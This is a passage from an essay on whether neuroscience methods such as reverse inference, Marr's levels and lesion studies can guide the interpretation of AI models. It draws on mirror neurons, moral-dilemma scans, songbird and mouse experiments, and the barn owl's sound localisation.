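For reasoning and social judgement, researchers have much less to check a name against. Krakauer and colleagues discuss mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another individual perform it. Researchers often interpreted this as evidence that the neurons let the monkey understand the other's intention, but the experiments included no separate test of whether the monkey understood anything. Someone could easily make the same mistake with a language model by naming a latent "understands deception" because it is active both when the model plans a lie and when it reads about one.

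Moral judgement is another difficult case. In one influential study, people considered dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, and the researchers inferred from their brain activity that some dilemmas engage emotion more than others. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* objects that the brain regions involved take part in many processes, so their activity is very weak evidence for the theory. Poldrack is less critical of the study because it also measured response times. In the more personal dilemmas, people took longer to approve of the harmful action than to reject it, which is consistent with emotional conflict. This makes the interpretation of the scans more plausible, though slow answers could have other causes.

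The Transmitter essay *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, by a co-author of the roadmap from Mineault and colleagues, concedes that many of the parts of cognition most relevant to AI safety are "poorly characterized". Its examples are how people resist adversarial examples (inputs with tiny changes that fool an AI system), balance competing rewards, and simulate other people's minds to cooperate.

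Two of these concern motivation and social thought, but resistance to adversarial examples partly concerns vision. Neuroscientists know vision well and can name many of the features that its neurons respond to, but even here they don't know why the whole system is so robust. In Marr's terms, they know a good deal about the representations and much less about the algorithm.

### Whether understanding has to come first

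Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers can train a model on data from some field, work out how the model operates, and treat what they find as a hypothesis about the field. The model may have found a solution that nature doesn't use, so the hypothesis needs evidence from new experiments, ideally ones that don't involve the model. Poldrack likewise allows that reverse inference can suggest ideas for later experiments to test. On this view, a doubtful name does little harm as long as everyone treats it as a guess.

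Hu and colleagues also set out principles for getting from an observation to a mechanism. Researchers should treat their choice of unit (a neuron, a latent or a whole circuit) as a hypothesis, and distinguish information that is present in the system from information the system uses. They should then find out what each part does, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same across models. Throughout, they should check how much a result depends on the measurement method.

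Two of the paper's examples from neuroscience show how much researchers can learn without psychological labels. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing a brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds soon sing again after the region is permanently destroyed. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits, so it exaggerates the region's own contribution. In mice preparing a movement, activity in a motor area recovers quickly after researchers silence it in one hemisphere, but not after they silence it in both. Each side can evidently restore the other. The researchers discovered this without naming what the mouse was thinking, although they did need a well-defined task.

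The barn owl is a good test of the opposing view. The psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed the scheme of delays and coinciding signals in 1948, and biologists later confirmed most of it in the owl's brain. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that recordings and anatomy alone would have led anyone to it. They may be right, but the theory didn't have to come from a person. If Jeffress had never proposed it, a researcher today might train a network to locate sounds, find delays inside it, and look for them in an owl. But without knowing that owls locate sounds by timing, the researcher would have no reason to train that network or notice the delays. So the computational level probably has to come first, but a model could then suggest the algorithm.

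This approach should work well where researchers can measure the outcome. If the known features don't fully explain an EEG model's accuracy, researchers can look for a new feature in the model, define it, and test whether it predicts diagnoses in other hospitals. They don't need to know in advance what the feature means.

Interpreting brain-trained models is much less promising when the subject is human values. Suppose such a model contains a latent that seems to track fairness. A good test would compare the latent with people's considered judgements in new situations where fairness conflicts with things that usually accompany it, such as politeness or equal shares. If people agree, their judgements could show whether "fairness" is the right name for the latent. But if they disagree about what is fair, brain scans would show how each person responds, not which response the model should learn.
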